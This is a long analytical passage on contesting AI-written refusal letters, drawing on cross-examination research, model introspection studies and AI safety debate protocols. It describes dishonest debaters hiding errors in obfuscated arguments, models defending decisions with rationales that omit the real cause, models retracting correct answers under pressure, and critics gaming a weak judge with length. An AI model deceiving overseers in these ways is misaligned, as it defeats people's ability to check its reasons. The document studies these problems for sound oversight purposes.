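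An examiner questioning a language model has no face to watch, but this is a small loss. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* cites a meta-analysis in which people who judged by a speaker's behaviour told truth from lies 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People also detect lies better from a transcript or an audio recording than from pictures alone.

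The content of the answers is more useful if the questions are good. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, had some participants commit a mock crime while others ran innocent errands. Everyone then had to convince an interviewer that they had run the errands. The questions covered small details, such as the colour of an office door, and the interviewer repeated them a week later without warning. Liars contradicted themselves and dodged questions more often than truthful participants did. A statistical model that counted contradictions and evasions together classified over 90% of participants correctly, compared with 54% for the interviewers using their own judgment.

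Cross-examination can also make honest witnesses less accurate. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), adults watched a video, and a trainee barrister cross-examined them about four weeks later. The barrister tried to change their answers on four points, and 73% changed at least one. They changed correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and their overall accuracy fell by 26%.

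Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, staged an event for 149 schoolchildren and coached some of them to lie about it. Coached children told the truth more often under cross-examination than when the ordinary interview was repeated. But cross-examination also led children who had told the truth from the start to retract it.

An admission made under cross-examination may not help the person who has to judge the testimony. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, studied witnesses who had picked a suspect from a line-up, some of whom then heard that they had chosen correctly. Under cross-examination, most admitted that this feedback might have influenced their recollections. Seeing the cross-examination did not make the 128 people who evaluated the testimony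 any better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. A tribunal could likewise be no better at judging an officer's testimony after she concedes that a risk score might have influenced her.

### A witness that writes each answer afresh

An official questioned months later has some memory of the decision, however poor, but a language model has none unless its operator supplies the relevant text. The model generates an answer at the hearing the same way it generated the refusal letter, and no step in that process looks up why it produced the earlier words.

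The operator determines how much of the earlier computation the model questioned at the hearing can access. If this copy of the model receives only the letter, it has no more information about the decision than the appellant. If the operator restores the exact prompt, file and letter and runs the same version of the model, it recomputes nearly the same intermediate values and can draw on them in its answer. But developers train models mainly to produce likely and helpful text, not to report these values, so the answer may not use them. And if a scoring system or an officer made the decision, the model that wrote the letter never computed the real reasons.

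In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that a model genuinely introspects, because it produces its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without information about how it reached that prediction. If they are right, the model's answer at the hearing is a second post-hoc rationale that defends the first.

The Louisiana case *State v. White*, described in *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, shows how little such questioning can reveal. In a videotaped police interview, a witness accused the defendant, White, of a shooting. The witness then lost his memory in an unrelated accident. At trial he could give his age and address and recognise himself on the tape, but he remembered neither the shooting nor the interview. The appeal court held that his presence in the witness box was enough. An appellant who questions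 a fresh copy of a model may learn as little about the original decision as White learned about the accusation, even though the model will answer fluently.

Language models are also suggestible. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic responded to models' correct answers by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking whether the model was sure. Claude 1.3, an older model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Young children respond similarly to gentler pressure. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) found in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* that four- and five-year-olds were more likely to change an answer when the person who asked again knew the right one. A child can reasonably infer that a knowledgeable adult wouldn't ask twice if the first answer had been correct. A model trained on human conversation and human ratings may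 follow the same pattern, so its retraction is poor evidence that the original reason was false.

Newer models' self-reports still change with the framing. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how aversive they found their situation and could call a tool named "reset_state", which did not change their functional state. After the call, the average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.66 to 3.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2.08 to 1.72 for GPT-5.1. Only the framing had changed, whether or not the ratings described anything real. A lawyer's choice of words could similarly change a model's account of a refusal.

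Asking a model for reasons can even alter its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares models' choices between risky options with and without a request to explain. For most conversational models, a one-sentence explanation made the choices more rational by the standards of economics, and a long mathematical one often undid some of the improvement. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, were largely unaffected. A tribunal that asks a model to decide a case again with an explanation may therefore be questioning a different decision from the one under appeal.

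### Questioning a separate copy

In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano was testing debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers before a less knowledgeable judge. People stood in for the AI systems. Dishonest debaters could often avoid being refuted by using a vague word in two senses. The team's remedy, published in 2020, was to let each side question an earlier copy of the other, because a model can't adjust its answer to an argument it hasn't seen.

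In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 when challenged on the first range, and 5 and 7 when challenged on the second. Each list looks right, but 5 appears in both.

1. The operator saves a copy of the debater at the moment it makes the claim.
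2. The argument continues, and the opponent notices that "between" is ambiguous.
3. The opponent asks the saved copy what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy has no information about the later argument, so it can't choose whichever meaning has become convenient.
4. If the copy answers "more than 5 and up to 10", the opponent attacks the claim about the second range, because only 7 qualifies. If the copy includes both ends, the opponent attacks the addition, because it counts 5 twice.
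5. If several copies give different meanings, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination makes a large difference in the idealised mathematics of debate. Debate alone lets a judge with limited time get correct answers to problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can predict each other's answers. An appellant can't predict how the department's model will answer and may not know which word to ask about. The proof also concerns whether an answer is correct, and a model can reach a correct answer for reasons that don't appear in its rationale.

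Suppose a council's model refuses a housing grant because the claimant was not "resident" at her address. She proves that she slept there every night, and the model replies that she wasn't on the electoral register. She points out that the scheme doesn't require registration, and the model replies that the scheme excludes people who don't live at the property. Both replies are true, but the first uses "resident" to mean registered and the second uses it to mean living there. Her lawyer could give several fresh copies of the model only the file and the letter, and ask what "resident" means in the letter. If they say it means registered, the refusal relies on a requirement the scheme doesn't contain. If they say it means living there, her evidence disproves the stated reason. If they disagree, the letter doesn't express a settled reason.

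Investigators have long kept witnesses apart for the same purpose. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders claim to have seen her with a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately, and they name different trees. Modern experiments suggest that his choice of question mattered. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviewed 20 studies and found that liars who had prepared together were often as consistent as people telling the truth. Unexpected questions, such as where things were in a room, distinguished the two groups better. In one experiment, researchers could correctly classify 60% to 80% of lying and truthful pairs by how closely partners' answers to such questions agreed.

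Copies of a model have the same training and read the same file, so they can make the same mistake and defend it in the same way without coordinating. When two strangers describe a car crash alike, their agreement is evidence because they could easily have differed. Agreement among ten copies of a model may add little to the evidence from one copy.

This is why the device misses stable, coherent falsehoods. Suppose the home insurer's software, which adds points for certain postcodes, refuses a claim because of the postcode. A language model that receives only the claim form and an instruction to refuse then writes that the policyholder reported the damage late. Every copy given the same material will probably cite lateness, with the same dates and the same 30-day limit. Further questioning can't reveal the postcode points, because none of the copies has any information about them. If one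 copy cited lateness and another cited missing receipts, the contradiction would at least show that the insurer's explanations don't depend on a single real cause.

### What consistent answers are worth

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, used cross-examination to detect factual errors automatically. One language model, the examinee, made a claim. Another, the examiner, asked it questions, followed up on the answers and ruled the claim correct or incorrect. In one exchange, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera but answered Hymenaeus when asked who the god was, and the examiner rejected the claim.

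With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the examiner caught 76% to 84% of false claims across four collections of questions. Of the claims it rejected, 82% to 87% were false. Asking the model only whether it was sure caught 18% to 36% of false claims. The models are obsolete, but the gap suggests that specific questions work better than a general invitation to reconsider. With GPT-3 in both roles, the share of false claims caught fell by about 6 to 7 percentage points when the examiner asked no follow-up questions.

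Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations themselves. In about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given false answers to the questions. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked for the number of corners, it again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges at each. The examinee's answers were wrong but consistent with each other, because both are true of a cube.

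The experiment also used questions whose answers anyone can look up, such as how many corners an octahedron has. There is no such reference for why a model refused a claim.

Questions about the decision itself get less consistent answers. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines models that judge whether two records refer to the same thing, as a benefits office might do to find duplicate claimants. A model's explanation of its judgment can name the details that mattered most or describe a change that would have reversed it. The two kinds of explanation agreed only to a limited extent, and changing the prompt did not fully solve the problem. Methods that tested the models from outside gave substantially more reliable explanations but took much more computing.

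Because models' answers also vary from one run to the next, Herrewijnen and colleagues object to treating a single run as definitive. The variation can help an appellant, though. One of Zaman and Srivastava's models had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a planted hint at least once in 16 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9,

which makes *p* about 13%. A single letter from that model would usually omit the hint, but a lawyer who could question 16 fresh copies would probably hear about it.

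Enough questions will eventually turn up a contradiction, even if the rationale is faithful. If each of 50 copies of the system independently has a 3% chance of garbling the rationale, the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. A tribunal should therefore ask how often the copies disagree.

It makes sense to treat a copy that mentions an extra ground differently from one that denies the ground in the letter. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* cites an experiment in which people recalled an event twice. Details they gave both times were 95% accurate, details they left out the second time were 93% accurate, and details they added the second time were 87% accurate, but contradictory details were only 49% accurate. No such figures exist for refusal letters.

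Contradiction can be stronger evidence than agreement. Suppose the copies agree 95% of the time when a rationale is faithful and 80% of the time when it is unfaithful. Agreement then multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which hardly justifies a hearing. Disagreement multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, which cuts them to a quarter. Even after a disagreement, the letter may give the real reason while some of the copies get it wrong.

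### Whether models can report their own processing

Questioning could do more than test consistency if models had *privileged access*, meaning information about their own processing that an outsider with the same text lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this access to hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. It also describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Further tests indicated that the model had relied on surface cues in the sentence, which an outsider could also use.

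*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model with the same information about that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

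The most direct test is to change something inside a model and check whether the model detects the change. Researchers at Anthropic did this by adding a pattern that represents a concept to a model's internal activations, without mentioning the concept in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models could sometimes detect the change, though not consistently, and acknowledges that some of the models' other claims about themselves are confabulated. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. So at least some self-reports depend on internal states.

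Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this amounts to introspection, because a model that only registered something unusual would pass the same test. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody tampered with its internal values. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two situations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models can detect a change but can't identify the concept. An appellant needs to know what influenced the decision, since the presence of an unusual influence isn't in itself a ground of appeal.

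Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment that resembles a common dispute about AI-written refusals, over whether the model relied on the file or on what it had learned in training. Models read false statements, such as "the capital of France is Rome", that contradicted facts they had learned. The researchers measured inside each model how strongly the learned fact and the false statement competed, and sorted the results into three categories. Each model then had to predict its own category. For the strength of the learned fact, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time and Llama 3 70B 46%.

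Simple classifiers that received only representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%. They had no access to the models' processing of the conflict. They may have had an advantage, though, because they could learn from up to 450 examples and the models were given 30. A model that correctly reports relying on a bank statement may likewise be inferring from the file which document was likely to matter, as the appellant's lawyer could.

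Training may help models report their reasons accurately. Singh and colleagues describe work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision and found that the models could report those weights accurately. The models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing a decision as they made it, but this wouldn't matter to an appellant as long as the same weights governed her case. Departments don't normally train their models this way, however. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), in which models were also trained to report internal signals, leaves open whether untrained models have privileged access.

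Appellants often most want to know what would have changed the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that models answer this badly. They tend to suggest changes so large that the result would obviously be different, and they struggle to find a change that is both small and sufficient. Suppose a model refuses a benefit to anyone who earns more than £20,000, and a claimant earned £20,400. Being told that she would have qualified with no income doesn't help her, though it is true. An answer of £20,300 is precise but false, because that income is still over the limit. Asking the models to predict their own behaviour first did not help significantly. The claimant can still use a precise answer, because rerunning the model with the suggested income would test it.

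## Letting two advocates argue before a judge who knows less

A claimant can rerun a model to test its answers, but she has to convince a tribunal member who may never have worked with such a system. The department can send its own expert, who may interpret the results differently. The argument for appeals assumes that the tribunal member can tell who is right after hearing both sides. AI safety researchers have studied a version of this assumption since 2018, because people increasingly have to supervise systems that know more than they do.

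### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue before a human judge. Two copies of a system receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. The copy that the judge thinks gave the most true and useful information wins, and the other copy loses. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each side gains by raising whatever damages the other's answer, so the judge can hear about problems, such as the passport, that they may not have thought of.

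The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system trained on many debates should learn that honesty wins. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They also proved a theorem about an idealised debate in which a fast but limited program replaces the human judge. Working alone, the program can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check quickly. With two opposed advisers, the first adviser's statement *x* has to survive every possible reply *y*. Write H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge sides with the first adviser on question *q*. The first adviser can be sure of winning if

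∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is a statement *x* that no reply *y* can defeat. Each further turn adds another condition of this kind, which is why long enough debates cover every problem in PSPACE.

Debate can let a limited judge check a long calculation. Suppose an insurer's fraud score is the sum of 1,024 small numbers, and the insurer states a false total. The opponent asks for the totals of the first and second halves of the list. If these add up to the stated total, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent says which. The insurer then splits that half in two, and they continue. After ten rounds, the judge has done ten additions and only has to look up the one number left. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a similar result for every problem that debate can decide. The amount the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's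 size, so doubling the file adds only a small, fixed amount of work.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Both debaters must play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and the judge must get the last small step right. Whatever the debaters reveal must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues observe that debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. In the insurance example, the opponent has to know which half-total is false, and the judge needs a list that the insurer can't alter.

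"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image-recognition program, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won on 74.4% of images when the liar didn't have to commit to a false answer, and on 88.9% when the liar had to name one digit at the start. The *Chenery* rule imposes a similar commitment by holding an agency to the grounds it gave at the time of its decision.

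### How an appeal differs from the game

Irving and colleagues call legal argument a useful analogy for debate, because experts in court explain technical matters to judges and juries who know little about them. But an appeal lacks several features that debate relies on.

The debaters in the game are copies of the same system, so they are equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. A department has lawyers, technical staff and experience of thousands of similar cases, while many appellants represent themselves. If the appellant can't answer effectively, the hearing becomes what debate researchers call consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is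 in the same position as that judge.

Debaters in the game also see the same evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations too, which should make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". In an appeal, however, only the department has the system, its prompts and its logs. Suppose one of the 1,024 numbers in the insurer's list is false and the policyholder has never seen the list. She has to guess which half contains the error at each of the ten steps, so her chance of finding it is 1 in 1,024.

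In the game, both debaters may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A department's lawyer normally has to defend the refusal or settle. Settling avoids defending a bad reason, but it also ends the argument before anyone has examined that reason, as happened twice in *Kumar*. A debater can also win the game by refuting one of the opponent's statements, while a refusal with two independent grounds may still stand after one is refuted.

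### Errors that nobody can find

A debate can mislead the judge even when the debaters are evenly matched. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that in their tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors lie, and nobody could find them when Barnes and Christiano wrote. The dishonest debater can also reply that the honest side's proof must contain a mistake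 too. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably learn to distrust this trick, but they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying.

In an appeal, the insurer might use a 200-step statistical analysis to defend its claim that postcodes played no part in a refusal. One of the steps contains a fatal error. The policyholder's expert has good evidence that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. If the tribunal only has time to check ten steps at random, it has a 5% chance of finding the error. If it misses the error, it sees ten sound steps, as it would if the whole analysis were correct.

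*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this problem. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability of being true, rather than find a flaw. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way. If neither can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. An insurer with a faulty 200-step analysis would have to show that some particular doubt about it was unreasonable, which it couldn't do reliably if it didn't know where the error was either.

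Under these rules, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using comparable computing power. An honest prover can win too, but only if it has a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. The July 2026 version uses a corrected definition of stability because the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error.

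The insurer's analysis is a good example of an unstable argument. If all 200 steps have to be right and mistakes in them are independent, the conclusion holds with probability

p²⁰⁰,

where *p* is the chance that any one step is right. This is 82% if *p* is 0.999 but only 13% if *p* is 0.99, and no tribunal could tell those two levels of reliability apart. Suppose the insurer instead ran five independent tests and relied on the majority. If each test is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time, and this falls only to 97% if each test is right 85% of the time.

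The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. Applying this rule in an appeal would require the department to support its reasons with stable arguments, and a legislature or court would have to decide whether to impose that burden of proof. The guarantee against dishonest provers is also harder to apply to appeals. The proof constructs the honest estimator by playing the prover against itself many times, and an appellant who meets the department once, without a copy of its system, can't prepare that way.

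### When only the debaters have the evidence

In the experiments closest to an appeal, the debaters have evidence that the judge can't see. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could show short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

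Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of the errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Better debaters should therefore improve debate and make consultancy worse. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy.

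Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question and found that debate between AIs helped judges answer correctly. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with neither. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference, which is a little discouraging for tribunals that rely on questioning.

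These results depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. A tribunal faces the same problem when an officer defends a refusal from memory or a department summarises its own logs.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) widened the test to nine tasks, with AI models as debaters and judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It clearly beat an unaided judge only on tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, and even there it didn't beat giving the judge the article. So much of debate's benefit in these experiments seems to come from getting evidence to the judge. If the decisive record in an appeal is short enough to read, giving it to the tribunal may help more than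 having two advocates argue about it.

Departments usually believe that their refusals are right. In another of the 2024 comparisons, Kenton and colleagues similarly let the adviser defend the answer it chose. Without an opponent, judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. With an opponent, they were much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

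### When the judge has the same material

Debate is less reliable when the debaters are more capable than the judge but have no document that the judge can't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of these human judges started with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers.

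| Experiment | Evidence hidden from the judge | Before or without help | After one adviser | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | A story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | A story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | A story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | None | 41% (debate group), 51% (adviser group) | 49% | 58% |

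The improvement from 41% to 58% is statistically significant. But the debate group started ten points lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve, and 58% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels, which many tribunals use. When they combined people's separate verdicts after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. When people instead discussed the debate among themselves, accuracy did not improve (63% before the discussion and 62% after). Panels might therefore benefit from recording their members' separate views before they confer.

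In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. One model solved coding or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, and in those three the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections as testimony rather than check them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

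Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds for people, a tribunal could get most of the benefit of a long hearing from one independent expert's report, as long as it checks the report, for instance by having someone rerun the disputed case. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more consistent success on contested factual claims, where debate beat consultancy for all five types of judge it compared.

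### What sways a judge

A debater can also win through presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories that the 369 human judges had not read. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

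The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single tactic had a significant effect. The study used only four stories. The researchers also kept only debates in which the tactic had already swayed at least one AI judge, so they may have overestimated the effect of a typical use of jargon. But a party that wanted to win could also select its arguments by trying them on AI judges first.

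*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had prepared for about eight hours. AI seems to have done better because it wrote more, averaging 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

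The results on accuracy are more worrying for tribunals. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also hardly noticed falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, and participants gave opinions on policy rather than deciding a case, so the findings apply most directly to a hearing where the appellant can't reply effectively.

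*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) finds that arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave people, and suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. Listeners who weren't confident about the subject found models' true and false claims equally persuasive. A tribunal member who is new to machine learning is likely to be such a listener. Khan and colleagues found instead that more persuasive debaters gained more from being right, but their debaters faced an opponent and had to support their claims with verified quotations.

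Limiting the length of arguments may help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. When critiques could be any length, they grew much longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept critics from explaining complicated objections. A tribunal could set similar limits on AI-written submissions, with exceptions for complicated cases.

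### Right answers and real causes

All of these experiments with right and wrong answers score the judge on questions such as what happened in a story, who committed a crime or whether a solution is correct, and none tests whether the judge can tell what caused a system to give its answer. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Debate worked well by that standard, since the model's best accuracy was 74.7% when it trained with a critic and 72.6% without one, and the judge remained better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a model could still have won by giving the right answer with a rationale it hadn't used.

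Suppose a home insurer refuses a claim because of the policyholder's postcode, but its letter cites late reporting, and the policyholder did report late. If two advocates debate whether the policy entitled the insurer to refuse, the insurer's advocate is arguing for the correct answer. Even a perfect judge would therefore side with the insurer, and the ruling would not expose that the letter misstated the reason for the refusal.

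Barnes and Christiano note that an honest debater may have to give an argument that "doesn't mirror the structure of the reasoning" behind its belief. An expert may reach a conclusion through intuition gained from many examples, and then have to construct steps that a layperson can check. A good argument in a debate can therefore be a post-hoc rationale. A tribunal that finds it convincing has learned something about whether the decision was right, but little about what produced it.

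The advocates could instead debate whether lateness caused the refusal. The theory doesn't rule this out, but the debate has to end in something the judge can check. A dispute about a story can end in a quotation from the text. Here the judge can't see the cause itself, and the policyholder's claim file can't settle the dispute because it shows both that she was late and where she lives, either of which could explain the refusal.

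To make the cause debatable, the insurer would first have to commit itself to a precise claim. Suppose it states that lateness caused the refusal and that nothing missing from the letter would have changed the result. Lateness then has to pass the causal test, and, with D(x) for the decision on her claim as before, the insurer is also committed to

D(x − f) = D(x) for every consideration *f* that the letter omits.

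This second commitment suits debate well, because a single counterexample refutes it. The policyholder only has to name one omitted consideration, such as her postcode, whose removal would have led the insurer to pay. She doesn't have to explain how the software works. If the system's answers vary from run to run, both commitments have to refer to how often the insurer would pay, and the parties should agree beforehand how large a difference counts.

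The judge would also need proof that the tests used the original version, prompt, settings and file as the system received it, including any summary written by another program. The results need the same protection as the quotations in the story experiments, so a neutral expert or both sides' experts together should run the tests. The policyholder must be able to choose some of the changes herself, because if the insurer picks them all, the judge is in effect hearing from only one advocate, as in a consultancy.

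Suppose the policyholder's expert removes the postcode, and the system pays the claim. The insurer objects that the software treats a blank postcode as an error and pays automatically. The expert then enters a real postcode from an area without a fraud flag, changing nothing else, and the system pays again. The judge can follow this short exchange without knowing any machine learning. If the system had refused both times, the insurer would have defended its letter only against the suspicion about the postcode.

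No one knows whether judges would decide such disputes accurately. To find out, researchers would need decisions whose real cause they had planted themselves. The procedure also works only for the part of a decision that software made. If an officer refused an application after reading an AI summary, the experts can rerun the summary without the invented robot panels, but they can't rerun the officer's judgment. For that part, the advocates have only the officer's testimony and any notes and logs.

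## What the appellant is allowed to see

A policyholder who wants to prove that her postcode decided her claim needs evidence held by the insurer. The argument for appeals depends on her being able to get that evidence, but many appellants receive only a letter, and some never learn that software was involved.

### Explanations chosen by one side

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, 2022) argue that an explanation produced after a decision is of little use to someone contesting that decision. They discuss systems that score a person from a table of facts, and programs that explain individual scores. Some of these programs, such as LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each fact contributed to the score. Others look for a change in the facts that would have reversed the decision, such as €10,000 more income.

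Bordt and colleagues begin their argument with the interests of the parties. When a company works with doctors to build a tool for detecting skin cancer, everyone wants the most informative explanation. When a bank refuses a loan and the customer suspects discrimination, the bank expects her to use the explanation against it, so it would prefer one she can't contest. They think most requests for explanations arise in situations like the loan refusal.

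They then argue that many explanations fit the same decision. Suppose a bank computes

S = I + 2J − 12F,

where *I* is the customer's income in thousands of euros, *J* is her years in her current job, and *F* is 1 if her postcode is flagged and 0 if it isn't. The bank lends if S is at least 50. A customer from a flagged postcode who earns €40,000 and has been in her job for five years scores 40 + 10 − 12, or 38. She would have received the loan with an income of €52,000, with 11 years in the job, or with an unflagged postcode. All three statements are true, and a rerun would confirm each of them.

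The bank decides which one she hears, and it will probably mention her income. A program that estimates contributions leaves the bank a similar choice. For a simple sum like this one, SHAP credits each fact with

w(x − x̄),

where *w* is the weight of the fact, *x* is the customer's value and *x̄* is the average value in a comparison group. If the bank compares her with all its applicants, 10% of whom live in flagged postcodes, her postcode contributes −12 × (1 − 0.1), or −10.8 points. If it compares her with applicants from her own postcode, the contribution is 0, because they all have the same flag. Neither figure is a miscalculation.

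Finally, the customer can't check the choice, because she has the letter but not the weights or the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues think an outside examiner would do little better. An examiner with limited access can at best confirm that the explanation is consistent with the decision, while one with more access would learn more by testing the decisions directly and wouldn't need the explanation.

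This argument doesn't require anyone to lie, because a program's default settings can select a convenient explanation without the bank intending it. Bordt and colleagues go too far when they write that the provider has no incentive to reveal how the system really works, since a public body has legal duties and may want to find its own mistakes. Their technical analysis also doesn't cover letters written by language models, though a model that can produce an argument for almost any ground has at least as much freedom as a program that must pick from the columns of a table. The explanation is of some use even to an examiner with full access, because it commits the bank to a claim that somebody can test.

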